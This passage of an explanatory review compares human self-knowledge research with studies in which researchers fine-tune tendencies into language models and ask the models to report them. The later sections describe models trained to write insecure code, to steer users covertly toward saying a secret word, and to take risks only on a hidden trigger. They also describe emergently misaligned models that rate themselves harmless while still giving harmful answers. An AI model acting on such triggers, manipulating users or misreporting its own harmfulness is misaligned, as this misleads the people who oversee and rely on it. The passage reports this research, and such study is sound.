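| Choices | Choosers | Choosers who used more than one attribute | Observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, same pairs for everyone | 0.80 | 0.75 | about 0.63 |
| Homes, new pairs for each person | 0.86 | 0.82 | no observers |
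| Films | 0.57 | 0.52 | about 0.32 |

About half the people choosing homes used a single attribute, compared with 15% of those choosing films. Anyone who did this could get a correlation of 1 just by naming that attribute, but the correlations stayed high when these people were excluded. Cash and Oppenheimer warn that the number of choices may have encouraged this strategy. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that repeated, low-stakes choices may push people towards simple strategies that are easier to report, but they found in simulations that they needed many choices to measure each person's weights accurately.

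People were less accurate about their method. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported which shortcuts they had and hadn't used, compared with about 17% expected by chance. Individuals ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and the researchers couldn't explain most of this variation. How introspective people rated themselves on questionnaires didn't predict how accurate they were.

Experts underestimated how accurately people report their weights. Morris and colleagues described the home-rental task to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation. The average prediction was 0.44, and among senior faculty it was 0.32. Only three experts predicted a correlation as high as 0.80. The experts' average prediction for method, 36%, was almost exactly right.

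The observers had more information than those in the 1977 work, who received only a general description. Each watched all of one chooser's choices, clicked on the same options, and then answered the same questions about that chooser's weights and method. Only the observers were paid more for accurate answers. For homes, the choosers' reports still explained twice as much of the variation in the fitted weights as the observers' reports did, and for films they explained five times as much.

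Morris and colleagues think introspection plausibly explains this advantage, but they don't claim to have proved it. A chooser might instead know from past experience that she hates small homes, a kind of private fact that Nisbett and Wilson allow people to know. If that explained the advantage, people with more experience of choosing homes should have been more accurate, but they weren't. Observers demographically similar to the chooser did no better than others, which suggests that choosers weren't just relying on beliefs common among people like them.

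The computer estimated the weights from the choices alone, so the observers had seen the evidence they needed but failed to make full use of it. An observer with statistical software might have matched or beaten the choosers. The studies therefore show that people know more about their weights than other people can work out by watching them, but not that this knowledge is missing from the record of their choices.

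These results contradict the stocking study less directly than they may seem to. A table of nine attributes gives people a short list of plausible reasons, and Nisbett and Wilson expect accurate reports in that situation. The researchers didn't ask people to estimate how much an option's position on the screen had affected them, and they excluded anyone who had chosen the option on the same side more than 80% of the time. Morris and colleagues suggest testing people with subtle visual cues known to change how they choose. If people could say how a cue had changed their decisions, background knowledge would be a much less likely explanation for their accuracy.

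### Learning a rule and learning a skill

A person can also learn to do something well without being able to describe how. Psychologists have studied this with category-learning tasks, in which people might see lines of different lengths and angles, sort each into category A or B, and find out whether they were right. In one version, length alone decides the category, so every long line belongs to A. People who learn this task can usually state the rule. In another version, the category depends on length and angle together, in a way that is hard to put into words. People can learn to sort these lines quite accurately, but they often can't describe how they do it, or they describe a simpler rule that doesn't match what they do.

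Gregory Ashby and Todd Maddox, two psychologists who developed this work, argue that the two versions depend on different learning systems. Other psychologists, including Ben Newell, dispute this. In either case, people who fail to state the second rule may be unaware of it, or they may just lack the words. "Long lines go in A" is easy to say, but most people would struggle to describe a trade-off between length and angle.

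In control tasks, too, performance and verbal knowledge can improve separately. In an experiment that Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent published in 1984, people ran a simulated sugar factory and tried to reach a target output by changing the size of the workforce. With practice, they got better at controlling the factory but no better at answering questions about how it worked. Verbal instruction improved their answers but not their control.

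Evidence also suggests that brain damage can impair habit learning while sparing people's ability to learn knowledge they can state, and vice versa. This would be hard to explain if a single ability supported both kinds of learning. Wood and colleagues describe studies of Parkinson's disease, which damages the striatum, a group of structures deep in the brain. Patients do badly on tasks that depend on habit learning, such as responding faster and faster to a repeating sequence, but can still learn such tasks by using knowledge they can state. People with amnesia from damage to the hippocampus or the area around it can still form habits, but have trouble retaining stateable knowledge and using it flexibly.

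### Are the tests of awareness too weak?

In *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014), Ben Newell and David Shanks argue that psychologists have been too quick to conclude that people are unaware of what guides them. They say many tests aren't sensitive enough to detect what people know. A good test should be reliable, cover the information people used, take place during the task or immediately afterwards, and provide the same cues people had when they acted. The factory questions may fail the second requirement, because a player might learn that hiring more workers is a good move in one particular situation without learning the general relationship that the experimenters ask about.

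In at least one well-known case, more detailed questions changed the conclusion about what people could report. In a gambling task, people choose cards from four decks, two of which offer large wins but lose money overall. Antoine Bechara and colleagues reported in 1997 that people started to favour the good decks before they could say which ones were good. When Tiago Maia and James McClelland repeated the task in 2004 with more detailed questions, they found that people who were choosing well could usually also say which decks were better.

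Tim Rakow applied Newell and Shanks's criticism to the weight method in a commentary on their article. The method requires researchers to make two estimates of how a person decides, one from her choices and one from her description. If the estimates disagree, the fault may lie in the fitted model or the questions rather than in her self-knowledge.

A detailed question can also give people the knowledge it is supposed to detect. Nisbett and Wilson report this concern about the experiments in which people said more plural nouns after an experimenter murmured "uh-huh", where persistent questioning may have suggested a connection that people hadn't noticed. They cite a 1969 study in which each participant believed he was the experimenter, while his supposed subject secretly rewarded something he did. Even under extensive questioning, participants reported no awareness of the connection between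 their behavior and the reward.

Both problems are smaller in the studies by Morris and colleagues. People reported on specific attributes soon after choosing, so the questions were a fairly sensitive test. The observers answered the same questions, so they also saw any hints in the wording.

### Habits

Habits are harder for people to report than deliberate choices. According to Wood and colleagues, people's intentions predict their behaviour when their habits are weak, but predict it poorly when their habits are strong. In one study, people with a strong habit of taking the bus kept taking it regardless of how they described their intention, such as getting to school or reducing their carbon footprint.

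*Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits*, a 2022 paper by Asaf Mazar and Wendy Wood, compares people's explanations of their behavior with measures of what influenced it. One of its two studies followed 112 American college students who drank coffee. Miller (2022), in *Wake up and smell the habit*, reports that the students rated tiredness as about twice as important as habit in prompting them to drink it. For a week, the researchers recorded the students' coffee drinking and tiredness every two hours, and they found that habit was as strong an influence as tiredness. Mazar and Wood explain in USC Dornsife's *To break unhealthy habits, stop obsessing over willpower* that the students were somewhat more likely to drink coffee when they were tired, so they were right that tiredness mattered but overestimated its importance relative to habit.

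The other study was an online experiment with 809 adults. Participants recalled a positive, negative or neutral memory and then practised pressing keys. The researchers then asked if they would help by doing some extra trials, and participants answered by pressing one key for yes or another for no. Those who had practised the "no" key extensively were more likely to refuse than those who had practised both keys equally. People tended to attribute their answer to their mood, but Miller reports that key practice influenced it far more.

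Each study makes up for a weakness in the other. The experimenters controlled the key practice, so they could show that it affected people's answers, but a response practised in one session is an unusual habit. Few people would think of it as a reason to refuse a request, so it resembles the position of the stockings. Coffee drinking is a familiar habit, but the researchers only observed it. If a student drinks coffee every morning and is usually tired in the morning, the effects of habit and tiredness are difficult to separate.

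Participants in *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits* favoured inner states over habit when explaining their behaviour, although the paper gives a reason to expect people to recognise their habits. People readily explain their own behaviour by their surroundings, and surroundings trigger habits. Carelessness is unlikely to explain the mistake, because participants continued to make it even when they could earn money for accuracy. They also made it about other people's behaviour, which they couldn't have explained by looking inward. This suggests that they were applying a general belief that people act on their feelings.

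People are more willing to mention habit when a question offers it as an answer. In *How habitual is everyday life?*, Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025) studied 105 people in the UK and Australia. According to the University of Surrey, participants received six prompts a day for a week, each asking what they were doing and whether habit or intention had triggered it. By their reports, habit had triggered 65% of their behaviours. Because this figure relies on participants' own answers, it shows that people will say they acted out of habit, but not that they can tell when they did.

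Questions about habits can also ask for things people never noticed. In *Reflecting on non-reflective action*, people thought aloud while filling in habit questionnaires. Only 10% of answers showed problems, but 90% of participants had a problem with at least one. One item asked whether they were always in the same place when they ate unhealthy snacks, since a familiar place is a typical trigger for a habit. One participant couldn't remember where they ate them.

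The human evidence therefore supports the contrast between rules, which people usually report well, and habits, which they usually report badly. But people can also report preferences that nobody taught them, at least when they have just used them deliberately to choose between clearly described options. For example, someone comparing coffee machines in a shop could probably say how much the price mattered to her. If asked a year later why she had switched the machine on that morning, she would probably say that she was tired, even if she had done it out of habit.

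## Whether people know their implicit attitudes

Since 2014, several teams have found that people can often predict how they will score on indirect tests of their attitudes. These tests measure implicit attitudes, for example from how quickly a person responds. Explicit attitudes are the evaluations people give when asked, such as "I feel equally warm towards both groups". The two often disagree, which had led many researchers to conclude that implicit attitudes are unconscious and that people can't report them. Psychologists now disagree about whether people predict their scores by noticing their own reactions or by working out what those reactions are likely to be.

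### The test and what people might not know

The best-known indirect measure is the Implicit Association Test, which researchers have also adapted for language models. In a version about children and adults, faces and words appear on a screen and the person sorts them with two keys. In one round, she uses one key for children and good words, and the other for adults and bad words. In another round, the pairings switch, so children share a key with bad words and adults with good words. If she is faster in the first round, her score indicates a preference for children. The score is the difference between her average times in the two rounds, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much her times vary. With averages of 700 and 800 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 250, she would score 0.4.

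*Relationships between the race implicit association test and other measures* describes the test's validity as heavily debated. Some researchers doubt that scores reflect automatic or unconscious attitudes. Others think that the race version measures the same thing as ordinary questions about race. If the second group is right, people's ability to predict their scores is unsurprising and doesn't show that they have access to a separate, hidden attitude.

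*Tell Me Your Biases*, a doctoral dissertation (Gödderz, 2023), describes three ways people could be unaware of an attitude, taken from earlier work by Bertram Gawronski and colleagues. Suppose a man is uneasy around dogs. He might not know that he is uneasy (content unawareness), that a childhood bite caused his unease (source unawareness), or that it makes him cross the street when he sees a dog (impact unawareness).

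Someone can know an attitude well and still miss its effects, as Nisbett and Wilson's students did when they rated the teacher with an accent. Studies in which people predict their scores on implicit attitude tests only test whether people know what their attitudes are. A woman who predicted her score perfectly might still not know where the attitude came from or how it affects the way she treats people.

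Explicit and implicit attitudes are only weakly related, with an average correlation of 0.24 in one meta-analysis, but this doesn't show that people are unaware of their implicit attitudes. They may hide an attitude they are ashamed of. They may also notice a flash of unease about a group, decide it is unjustified and report their considered opinion instead. Even if people were completely honest and knew their own attitudes, errors in both measures would weaken the correlation. Gawronski (2019) argued that there was no evidence that people are unaware of the mental contents behind their implicit biases.

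### Predicting test results

In four studies published in 2014, Adam Hahn and colleagues asked students at an American university to predict their scores before they took the tests. The students first rated how warmly they felt towards various groups on a scale from 0 to 100. They then looked at pictures of the groups in five tests and predicted which group each test would show they preferred, and how strongly. Three tests compared Black, Latino and Asian people with White people, one compared celebrities with ordinary people, and one compared children with adults.

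For each student, the researchers calculated the correlation between the five predictions and the five scores. According to Gödderz, the average was 0.54. The average correlation between the warmth ratings and the scores was only 0.20, and the ratings added no information about the scores beyond the predictions. Each student's correlation is very imprecise because it is based on only five tests, so the average is more informative.

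People can score well on this measure by getting the pattern right, even if they get the sizes wrong. Suppose a student predicts a mild preference for White people over Black people and almost none for White people over Asian people. If the tests find a strong preference and a moderate one, her pattern is correct, although she has understated both. The researchers also compared students with one another on each test, to see whether those who predicted more bias showed more. That correlation was lower, at about 0.31. On average, students also expected to show less bias than the other students, which can't be true of the whole group.

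Hahn and colleagues found that the accuracy did not depend on whether they described implicit attitudes as a person's true attitudes or as associations learned from the culture. It also did not depend on how much they explained about the test or how much experience students had with it.

A more serious concern is that the students may have known which preferences are common in their society and assumed they shared them. To test this, the researchers compared each student's scores with a randomly chosen other student's predictions about herself. Those predictions matched the scores less well than the student's own predictions did. In one study, students also predicted the scores of an average student at their university. Their predictions about themselves still explained some of the pattern in their scores that their predictions about the average student didn't.

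Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn (2024), in *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited*, combined 17 studies that used this procedure. (Goedderz and Gödderz are the same person.) People predicted their patterns better than chance in every study. The dissertation contains an earlier version of the analysis, with 1,734 participants and these average correlations:

| Compared with a person's own test scores | Average correlation |
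|---|---|
| Her own predictions | 0.44 |
| A random other participant's predictions | 0.33 |
| Her explicit ratings | 0.23 |

The meta-analysis isn't an independent check, because Hahn conducted or closely supervised all 17 studies, one of which combines the original studies from 2014. But it includes many unpublished studies, which makes it less likely that the team published only its successes. The results were also similar in Germany and North America, although public debate about implicit bias is much less common in Germany.

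*Self-Awareness and Stereotypes* (Rahmani Azad, Goedderz and Hahn, 2022) extended the finding to five tests of gender stereotypes. It found that people could predict their results, and that their own predictions were again more accurate than other participants' predictions of those results. *Further Evidence That People Are Aware of Their Implicit Attitudes* (Andreychik, Conlon and colleagues, 2023), by a separate team, reported accurate predictions for two other popular measures of implicit attitudes.

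### Why the controls leave room for inference

The random participant's predictions in the table were three-quarters as accurate as the person's own, so much of the accuracy could come from knowledge that people in the same group share. The rest shows that people know something about their scores that a random participant doesn't, but this could be their explicit attitude rather than their implicit one. For example, a woman who knows that she finds celebrities irritating can use that fact to predict her score.

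The researchers controlled for explicit attitudes, but in a separate analysis from the one that used other people's predictions. A participant could therefore pass both tests without any access to her implicit attitudes, by combining her own opinions with what she knew about her society. Her knowledge of society would make her predictions more accurate than her explicit ratings, and her knowledge of her own opinions would make them more accurate than a stranger's.

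The dissertation provides some evidence that people use their explicit attitudes when making their predictions. Gödderz found that the predictions were related to both people's explicit ratings (0.43) and their actual scores (0.34), even after she controlled each for the other.

Goedderz and Hahn (2024), in *Awareness and Calibration*, dealt with cultural knowledge more directly by asking 105 German university students to predict their results on tests that compared plain bread with rolls, croissants, crispbread, cake and sweet pastry. Tastes in baked goods vary more from person to person than attitudes to social groups do, so knowing what most people prefer is less help in making these predictions. Yet the students predicted their patterns of results about as well as other German participants had predicted theirs for social groups. They were also better than those participants at judging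 how strong their preferences were compared with other people's, perhaps because a strong preference for cake is less embarrassing to admit than a racial one.

This makes it unlikely that people only repeat what they know about their culture, but they could still be inferring their scores from their explicit attitudes. A student who loves croissants and finds crispbread dull can easily use those preferences to predict her scores, and the researchers had asked her how much she liked each food just before she made her predictions.

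### Less accurate predictions online

Morris and Kurdi, in *Awareness of implicit attitudes*, repeated the social-group procedure and found a considerably smaller effect than Hahn and colleagues had. They thought the most obvious difference between the studies was that they had tested a relatively diverse sample of adults online. They also listed differences in test length, picture layout and response scale. Morris and Kurdi asked about explicit attitudes after the predictions, while Hahn and colleagues had asked beforehand.

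In the meta-analysis by Goedderz and colleagues, the average correlation was similarly higher in laboratory studies (0.47) than in online ones (0.27). People may concentrate less at home, or they may be more willing to admit to a bias in a laboratory, where they expect the researcher to find out anyway. But the online studies recruited mostly from the general public, while the laboratory studies used students, so the setting may not be the reason for the difference.

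In the online studies, explicit ratings had almost no relationship to test scores, but people's predictions followed their explicit ratings even more closely than in the laboratory. When Goedderz and colleagues controlled for explicit attitudes, the gap in accuracy became much smaller. They conclude from their results as a whole that people are largely aware of their implicit attitudes. On this view, the online participants had about as much insight as the students, but their explicit attitudes made their predictions less accurate. Much the same pattern would be expected if people inferred their implicit attitudes from their explicit ones, since those predictions should get worse when explicit attitudes are a poor guide.

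### Surprise and attention

People are often surprised by their scores, which is odd if they can predict them. Gödderz suggests that many implicit attitudes are "preconscious", meaning that people can become aware of them but usually don't, because they aren't paying attention. This resembles Morris's idea that people miss mental processes the way they miss the gorilla in the inattentional blindness experiment.

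In her experiments, people were less surprised by feedback about racial bias if they had first predicted their scores or if the researchers had encouraged them to pay attention to their reactions. Explaining implicit bias in a less threatening way made no difference on its own. *Facing one's implicit biases*, by Hahn and Gawronski, reports related experiments in which people predicted their responses to pictures of minority groups. Afterward, their explicit preferences were closer to their implicit ones and they were more willing to acknowledge racial bias.

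These results fit the idea that people notice a reaction once they look for it, but people might instead infer that they are probably biased. Either would make them less surprised to hear that they are biased and more willing to say so, so the results don't show how they learned about the bias.

### Creating attitudes that conflict

Researchers can separate inference from access only when the two lead to different predictions. They rarely do for familiar groups, because a person's opinions, her knowledge of her society and her implicit attitude may all lead to the same predicted score. Kurdi, Melnikoff and Morris (2024), in *Awareness of Experimentally Created Implicit Attitudes*, therefore created new attitudes and tried to move the explicit and implicit ones in opposite directions.

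In a simplified, invented example, people read that a stranger called Daniel is generous, but repeatedly see his photograph beside unpleasant images. They say they like him, but an indirect test shows a negative reaction. Before the test, the researchers ask them to predict the result. Someone who reasons from her opinion of Daniel will predict a positive score, while someone who can detect her automatic reaction should predict a negative one.

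A participant could correctly predict her implicit attitude without detecting it. She might infer it from a causal theory, such as the belief that people come to dislike whatever they see beside unpleasant things. A wrong prediction that matches her explicit attitude is more informative, because it is hard to explain if she can easily detect her implicit one.

At a 2024 conference, Kurdi and colleagues presented four studies with 4,448 participants. People's predictions were either unrelated to their actual implicit attitudes or accurate only for those whose implicit and explicit attitudes agreed. *Awareness of implicit attitudes reexamined*, a later report on the project that was a preprint in February 2026, covers eight experiments with 6,794 participants. The two samples probably overlap, so their totals shouldn't be added together.

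In the eight experiments, people acquired attitudes either by forming impressions of others or through conditioning, in which people learn from repeated pairings. The researchers measured implicit attitudes with the Implicit Association Test and with a priming task, which measures how a picture affects a person's response to the word that follows it. The results were similar across methods and measures.

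The report gives its results as β, a standardised measure of the size of an effect or relationship. The experiments shifted explicit attitudes by an average of 0.49 and implicit attitudes by 0.20 in the opposite direction. People's predictions of their implicit attitudes shifted by 0.31 in the same direction as their explicit attitudes, so on average people got the direction of the change wrong.

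An average could still hide some individual knowledge. If Daniel's photograph affected one woman less than it affected others, she might have correctly predicted a more positive score than they did. Across individuals, predictions were weakly related to implicit attitudes (β = 0.20). The relationship was stronger among people whose explicit and implicit attitudes agreed (β = 0.38) than among people whose attitudes diverged (β = 0.11). If these figures are treated as correlations, predictions accounted for about 14% of the variation in implicit attitudes in the first group and about 1% in the second.

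If people infer their implicit attitudes from their explicit ones, they should predict them well only when the explicit attitude is a good guide, and this is roughly what the researchers found. If people could detect their implicit attitudes directly, the accuracy of their predictions shouldn't depend much on whether the two agreed. The researchers conclude that implicit attitudes are largely unconscious and that people predict them mainly by inference.

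The difference between 0.38 and 0.11 is weaker evidence than the result for the averages. The experimenters could push people's attitudes apart, but they couldn't decide whose attitudes would diverge. Indirect tests are also imprecise, so some people whose attitudes agreed may have seemed to diverge because of an error in their score, which even someone with perfect self-knowledge couldn't have predicted. Such random errors are much less likely to explain why the average prediction moved in the wrong direction.

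A defender of access could also argue that newly created attitudes are an unfairly hard test. Gödderz proposes that people notice an automatic reaction only if it is strong enough and they pay attention to it. The experiments changed implicit attitudes less than half as much as explicit ones, so the reactions may have been too faint to notice. A lifelong fear of dogs might be much easier to detect than a slight dislike of a stranger formed minutes ago. Researchers could test this by creating stronger implicit attitudes and training people to attend to their reactions. If people still predicted scores that matched their explicit attitudes, this defence would be much weaker.

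People can often predict their implicit attitudes towards familiar things. The experiments with created attitudes are consistent with this, and suggest that people make these predictions largely by inference, though some may also notice a strong reaction when they look for it. A woman who correctly predicts that a test will show a bias against some group may have relied on her own opinions and on what she knows about her society. If so, she would probably miss a bias that conflicted with both.

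## Models asked about tendencies that researchers trained into them

Researchers who study people rarely know in advance what an accurate self-report would be. They have to use a person's choices to estimate how much weight she gives each factor, or her response times to estimate her attitude, and any error in the estimate looks like an error in her self-knowledge. With a language model, researchers can train in a tendency first and ask about it afterwards. They fine-tune the model on examples that show the behaviour without describing it, so if the model later calls itself risk-seeking, it isn't repeating a sentence from that training.

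The model could still be guessing from what it knows about chatbots in general. Researchers can rule this out by training opposite tendencies into two copies of a model, so that one seeks risk and the other avoids it. A guess based on the typical chatbot would be the same for both copies, so it could be right about only one. Researchers can also choose the tendencies at random, so that knowing about other chatbots doesn't help the model guess its own tendencies.

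### Risky choices, insecure code and a word game

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained both risk-seeking and caution into models. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, by Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), describes the training examples as choices between a risky option and a safe one, with neither labelled as such. After the training, Betley and colleagues asked a model how it would describe its predisposition when choosing between two lotteries. It answered "Risk-seeking", as quoted in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*.

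Betley and colleagues also trained models to write insecure code and to play a game called Make Me Say. In the game, the model tries to get someone to say a secret word, such as "ring", without saying it or revealing the goal. The insecure code is a useful test because the true answer is unflattering, so a model that admits to writing unsafe programs isn't just repeating the usual description of a helpful assistant.

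Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated all three experiments with smaller models. Some of their questions gave the model a lot of help, such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" A model that answers this correctly has only chosen between two options it was given, and it might not have mentioned security if asked about its faults in general. The questions about the game were harder. One asked the model to pick from a list of ten the word it wanted the user to say, and another asked for a dictionary definition of the word.

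In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model to take risks only when a particular cue, or trigger, was present. When Wang and colleagues tried this with Gemma 3 12B, an openly available Google model, it learned almost perfectly when to take risks. But on questions about whether it had such a trigger, it scored lower than it had before training. Betley and colleagues had got better results, so the failure isn't universal, but it shows that a model can follow a conditional rule very accurately without being able to report it.

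### Reporting random weights

"Risk-seeking" describes a broad tendency in one word. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) asked models for numbers instead. Adam Morris, who led the human studies of decision weights, was on the team, and the method is similar to the one used in those studies.

The researchers invented 100 shoppers, each with a famous name and one kind of purchase to make. Macbeth always chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed on five attributes, and the researchers gave each shopper a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each shopper, without including the weights.

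Each model then made 50 new choices on behalf of each character, and the researchers fitted weights to those choices as they would for a person. In separate conversations, they asked the model to imagine making a choice and to report only how heavily it was weighing each attribute. The model couldn't look back at its choices, because none of them appeared in these conversations.

The first row of the table shows how the planted weights correlate with the weights fitted to the model's choices. The other rows show how the fitted weights correlate with the reported ones.

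| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Planted and fitted weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reports by the original model, before any of this training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after further training on self-report | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Unplanted weights, before training on self-report | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Unplanted weights, after training on self-report | 0.71 | 0.70 |

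The original models' reports were almost unrelated to the weights, so guessing from common sense can't explain the 0.54 and 0.50. Training on choices alone gave the models tendencies that they could then report with some accuracy.

The correlations alone don't show that the models knew more than whether each character liked or disliked each attribute. Suppose a model knew only that and always answered 50 or −50. The average size of a planted weight is about 50, and the standard deviation of the weights is about 57.7, so its answers would correlate with the planted weights at 50 / 57.7, or about 0.87. If the model got the sign right 81% of the time, the correlation would be about 0.54.

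The questions were also about characters. For example, after training on 50 of Macbeth's choices, the model said how much ceiling height would matter to it if it were Macbeth. A person doing this would be an observer, like the people in Morris and colleagues' study who estimated someone else's weights. The models' first scores fall between those observers' scores for homes and for films.

It is hard to tell whether a model was describing its own weights or Macbeth's, because the two were so similar. The informative cases would be those in which they differ, as with the clinician whose practice has drifted from her textbook. If training had left a model giving ceilings less weight than Macbeth does, only an accurate report of the model's own weight would show the difference.

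### Training models to report better

Plunkett and colleagues next trained the models on correct reports. They showed each model the planted weights for half of the characters and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves. The correlations rose to about 0.75. Plunkett and colleagues compare this with the correlation of about 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found in people. However, the people had no training in self-report and were describing their own preferences.

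After practice at reporting the weights that researchers had trained into them, the models also reported other weights much more accurately. The researchers tested this with 100 new characters making choices, such as Jean Valjean choosing a breakfast cereal. The models had to rely on their existing assumptions about each character's tastes.

This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to train models to describe themselves, but the weights were no longer random, so a model could do well by using common sense. If it thinks Valjean would want cheap cereal, that belief can guide both its choice and its report. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, a later paper that Plunkett also worked on, found that most untrained models reported such weights better than chance, and suggested common sense as the reason. Practice may have taught the models to turn common sense into more accurate numbers.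 Researchers could test this by asking another model to estimate the same weights.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found less transfer when they trained models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models could learn to predict the behaviour in the records, but they didn't get broadly better at predicting their other behaviours. The training also changed the recorded behaviour, so a trained model was partly describing how it behaved before training. Researchers who train a model to report a tendency therefore need to measure the tendency again afterwards.

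Blandfort and Pawar studied varied behaviours, including lying under pressure and misusing tools, while Plunkett and colleagues studied only choices between products and similar options. The two results are compatible if practice helps a model answer closely related questions but does little for its self-knowledge in general. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested anything beyond such choices.

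### Two explanations

A model could learn to describe a planted tendency by inferring a general rule from its training examples. Models can do this with facts about the world. In a 2024 experiment by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, which Wang and colleagues repeated, a model was trained on the distances and directions between various cities and a place with a name like "City 12345". No single example identified the place, but afterwards the model could name it and answer other questions about it. A model that can identify London from scattered distances might also recognize that it takes risks after training on many examples of gambles.

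Alternatively, training on risky choices might directly change how the model talks about itself. Plunkett and colleagues raise the possibility that fine-tuning had this side effect in their own experiment. It may have made the models behave in a certain way and also disposed them to describe that behaviour accurately, without introspecting. Singh and colleagues say the experiment had strong controls against guessing, but those controls can't rule out self-knowledge stored during training.

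Bozoukov and colleagues investigated how small a change to a network can produce accurate self-description. A layer in a network takes in a list of numbers, x, and multiplies it by a table of weights, W. Instead of changing W, researchers can leave it alone and train an adapter, a small addition to the layer. The smallest kind, a rank-1 adapter, works like this:

output = Wx + s(a · x)b

Here a and b are lists of numbers that training adjusts, and s is a fixed scale. Multiplying a by x gives a single number, so the adapter always adds a multiple of the same pattern, b, and the input affects only the size and sign of that multiple. In a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, training adjusts 8,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

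A steering vector is simpler still:

output = Wx + v

A vector adds the same list of numbers, v, for every input. Bozoukov and colleagues trained adapters and vectors on examples of the behaviour, then measured how often the models answered questions about themselves correctly.

| Planted behaviour | Large adapter in every layer | Rank-1 adapter in one layer | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 100% | 100% | 100% |
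| Insecure code | 82% | 85% | 87% |
| Word game, "ring" | 72% | 66% | 66% |
| Word game, "spring" | 68% | 56% | 61% |

The small adapter did about as well as the large one for risk and code, and somewhat worse for the word game. The researchers report only the results from its best layer for each task, which probably overstates its performance a little.

Wang and colleagues had already found the same thing for risky choices, and looked at which words the added pattern made more likely. For a model trained to be cautious, these included "cautious" and words for "reduce" in several languages. They suggest that the original model already had a representation of caution, which it used for many purposes, and that training pushed the network towards it. This made the model choose the safe option and also made "cautious" a more likely answer to a question about itself.

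This would explain how a model can describe a tendency without observing it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* instead interprets the result as a sign that such self-knowledge comes at least partly from an introspective mechanism. The disagreement is partly about definitions. A push towards "cautious" may satisfy Comsa and Shanahan's looser definition of introspection, but nobody has shown that it meets Singh and colleagues' second condition.

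Bozoukov and colleagues also tried the vector for risk on the questions about code, and the vector for code on the questions about risk. The models described themselves correctly only about 10% to 22% of the time. The researchers conclude that self-awareness is specific to each domain. But the result fits equally well with one general mechanism that describes whatever behaviour a vector represents. A vector for risk would give a model no information about its code, even if the model had such a mechanism.

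The single-vector account is also harder to apply to Plunkett and colleagues' models, which learned 500 separate weights. A single vector could not make a model favor low ceilings when choosing as Macbeth and a quiet refrigerator when choosing as Thor. Training must have stored something more detailed, which the models used when choosing and perhaps also when reporting.

### When behaviour and self-description come apart

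If every planted behaviour automatically brought an accurate description with it, the two should appear and disappear together. Several experiments show that they don't.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* repeated the weight experiment with Qwen3, a family of openly available models, and tested the largest one at different stages of training. Early on, its choices already followed the planted weights closely (0.82), but its reports had little relation to its choices (0.25). Later, its choices followed the weights slightly more closely (0.92), and its reports had become accurate (0.83), although nobody had trained it to report anything.

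Self-reporting also depended on model size. Models of every size learned to choose well, but among the Qwen3 models only the one with 32 billion parameters began to report the planted weights. Two smaller ones ended up giving reports that tended to be the opposite of the truth. In Google's Gemma family, the model with 31 billion parameters also gave strong self-reports, while a much smaller one did not.

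The researchers also found that the planted preferences took effect five or six layers earlier in the accurate reporter than in inaccurate ones. They suspect that preferences stored late in the network can still affect choices but arrive too late for the parts that put things into words. They tested this with a 14-billion-parameter model that had learned to choose well but couldn't report its weights. When they limited training to the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, its reports improved markedly.

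They then trained 32 pairs of small adapters, each pair on the choices of one new character. Both adapters in a pair led to good choices, but only one led to accurate reports. For each adapter, they measured how much every component contributed to choosing and to reporting, then compared the two patterns. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern, similarity averaged 0.34 for the adapters that led to accurate reports and 0.08 for the others.

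This is some of the best evidence that an accurate report and the behaviour it describes can have a common cause. It counts against the idea that these models learned to make the choices and separately learned a description that happens to match. But 0.34 is far from complete overlap, and the reports were again about fictional characters. A model could use the same facts about Gregor Samsa to choose a washing machine for him and to describe his tastes.

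A model's self-description can also change more than its behaviour does. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on either wrong answers to trivia questions or insecure code. Such training can make a model harmful in unrelated ways, such as insulting people or giving dangerous advice. The researchers then retrained the models on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, they asked the models whether they were good or evil, honest or dishonest, and so on.

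On a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful), the models' average self-rating rose from 0.04 to 0.53 after the bad training and fell to 0.19 after the correction. Across 15 versions of the models, those that behaved more harmfully generally rated themselves as more harmful, with a rank correlation of 0.79. The training examples contained only wrong answers or unsafe code, so the self-ratings reflected a change that went well beyond the examples.

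However, the correction lowered the trivia models' average self-rated harmfulness from 0.62 to 0.14, but their measured harmfulness only from 0.71 to 0.43. The largest model's measured harmfulness fell to 0.18, an almost complete recovery, so the two smaller models must have averaged about 0.56. Those two again described themselves as fairly harmless but still gave harmful answers when provoked. The researchers counted only the worst of ten answers to each question, which raises every model's score, but the untrained models still averaged just 0.07.

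A developer who relied on these self-ratings would have noticed the original damage but overestimated the repair. The high ratings after the bad training are also ambiguous, because a model that has become inclined to say shocking things might call itself evil for that reason, even if it has no information about how it behaves.

### Planting by demonstration and by description

Researchers can train a behaviour into a model using documents that describe the behaviour instead of examples that show it. This method resembles verbal teaching.

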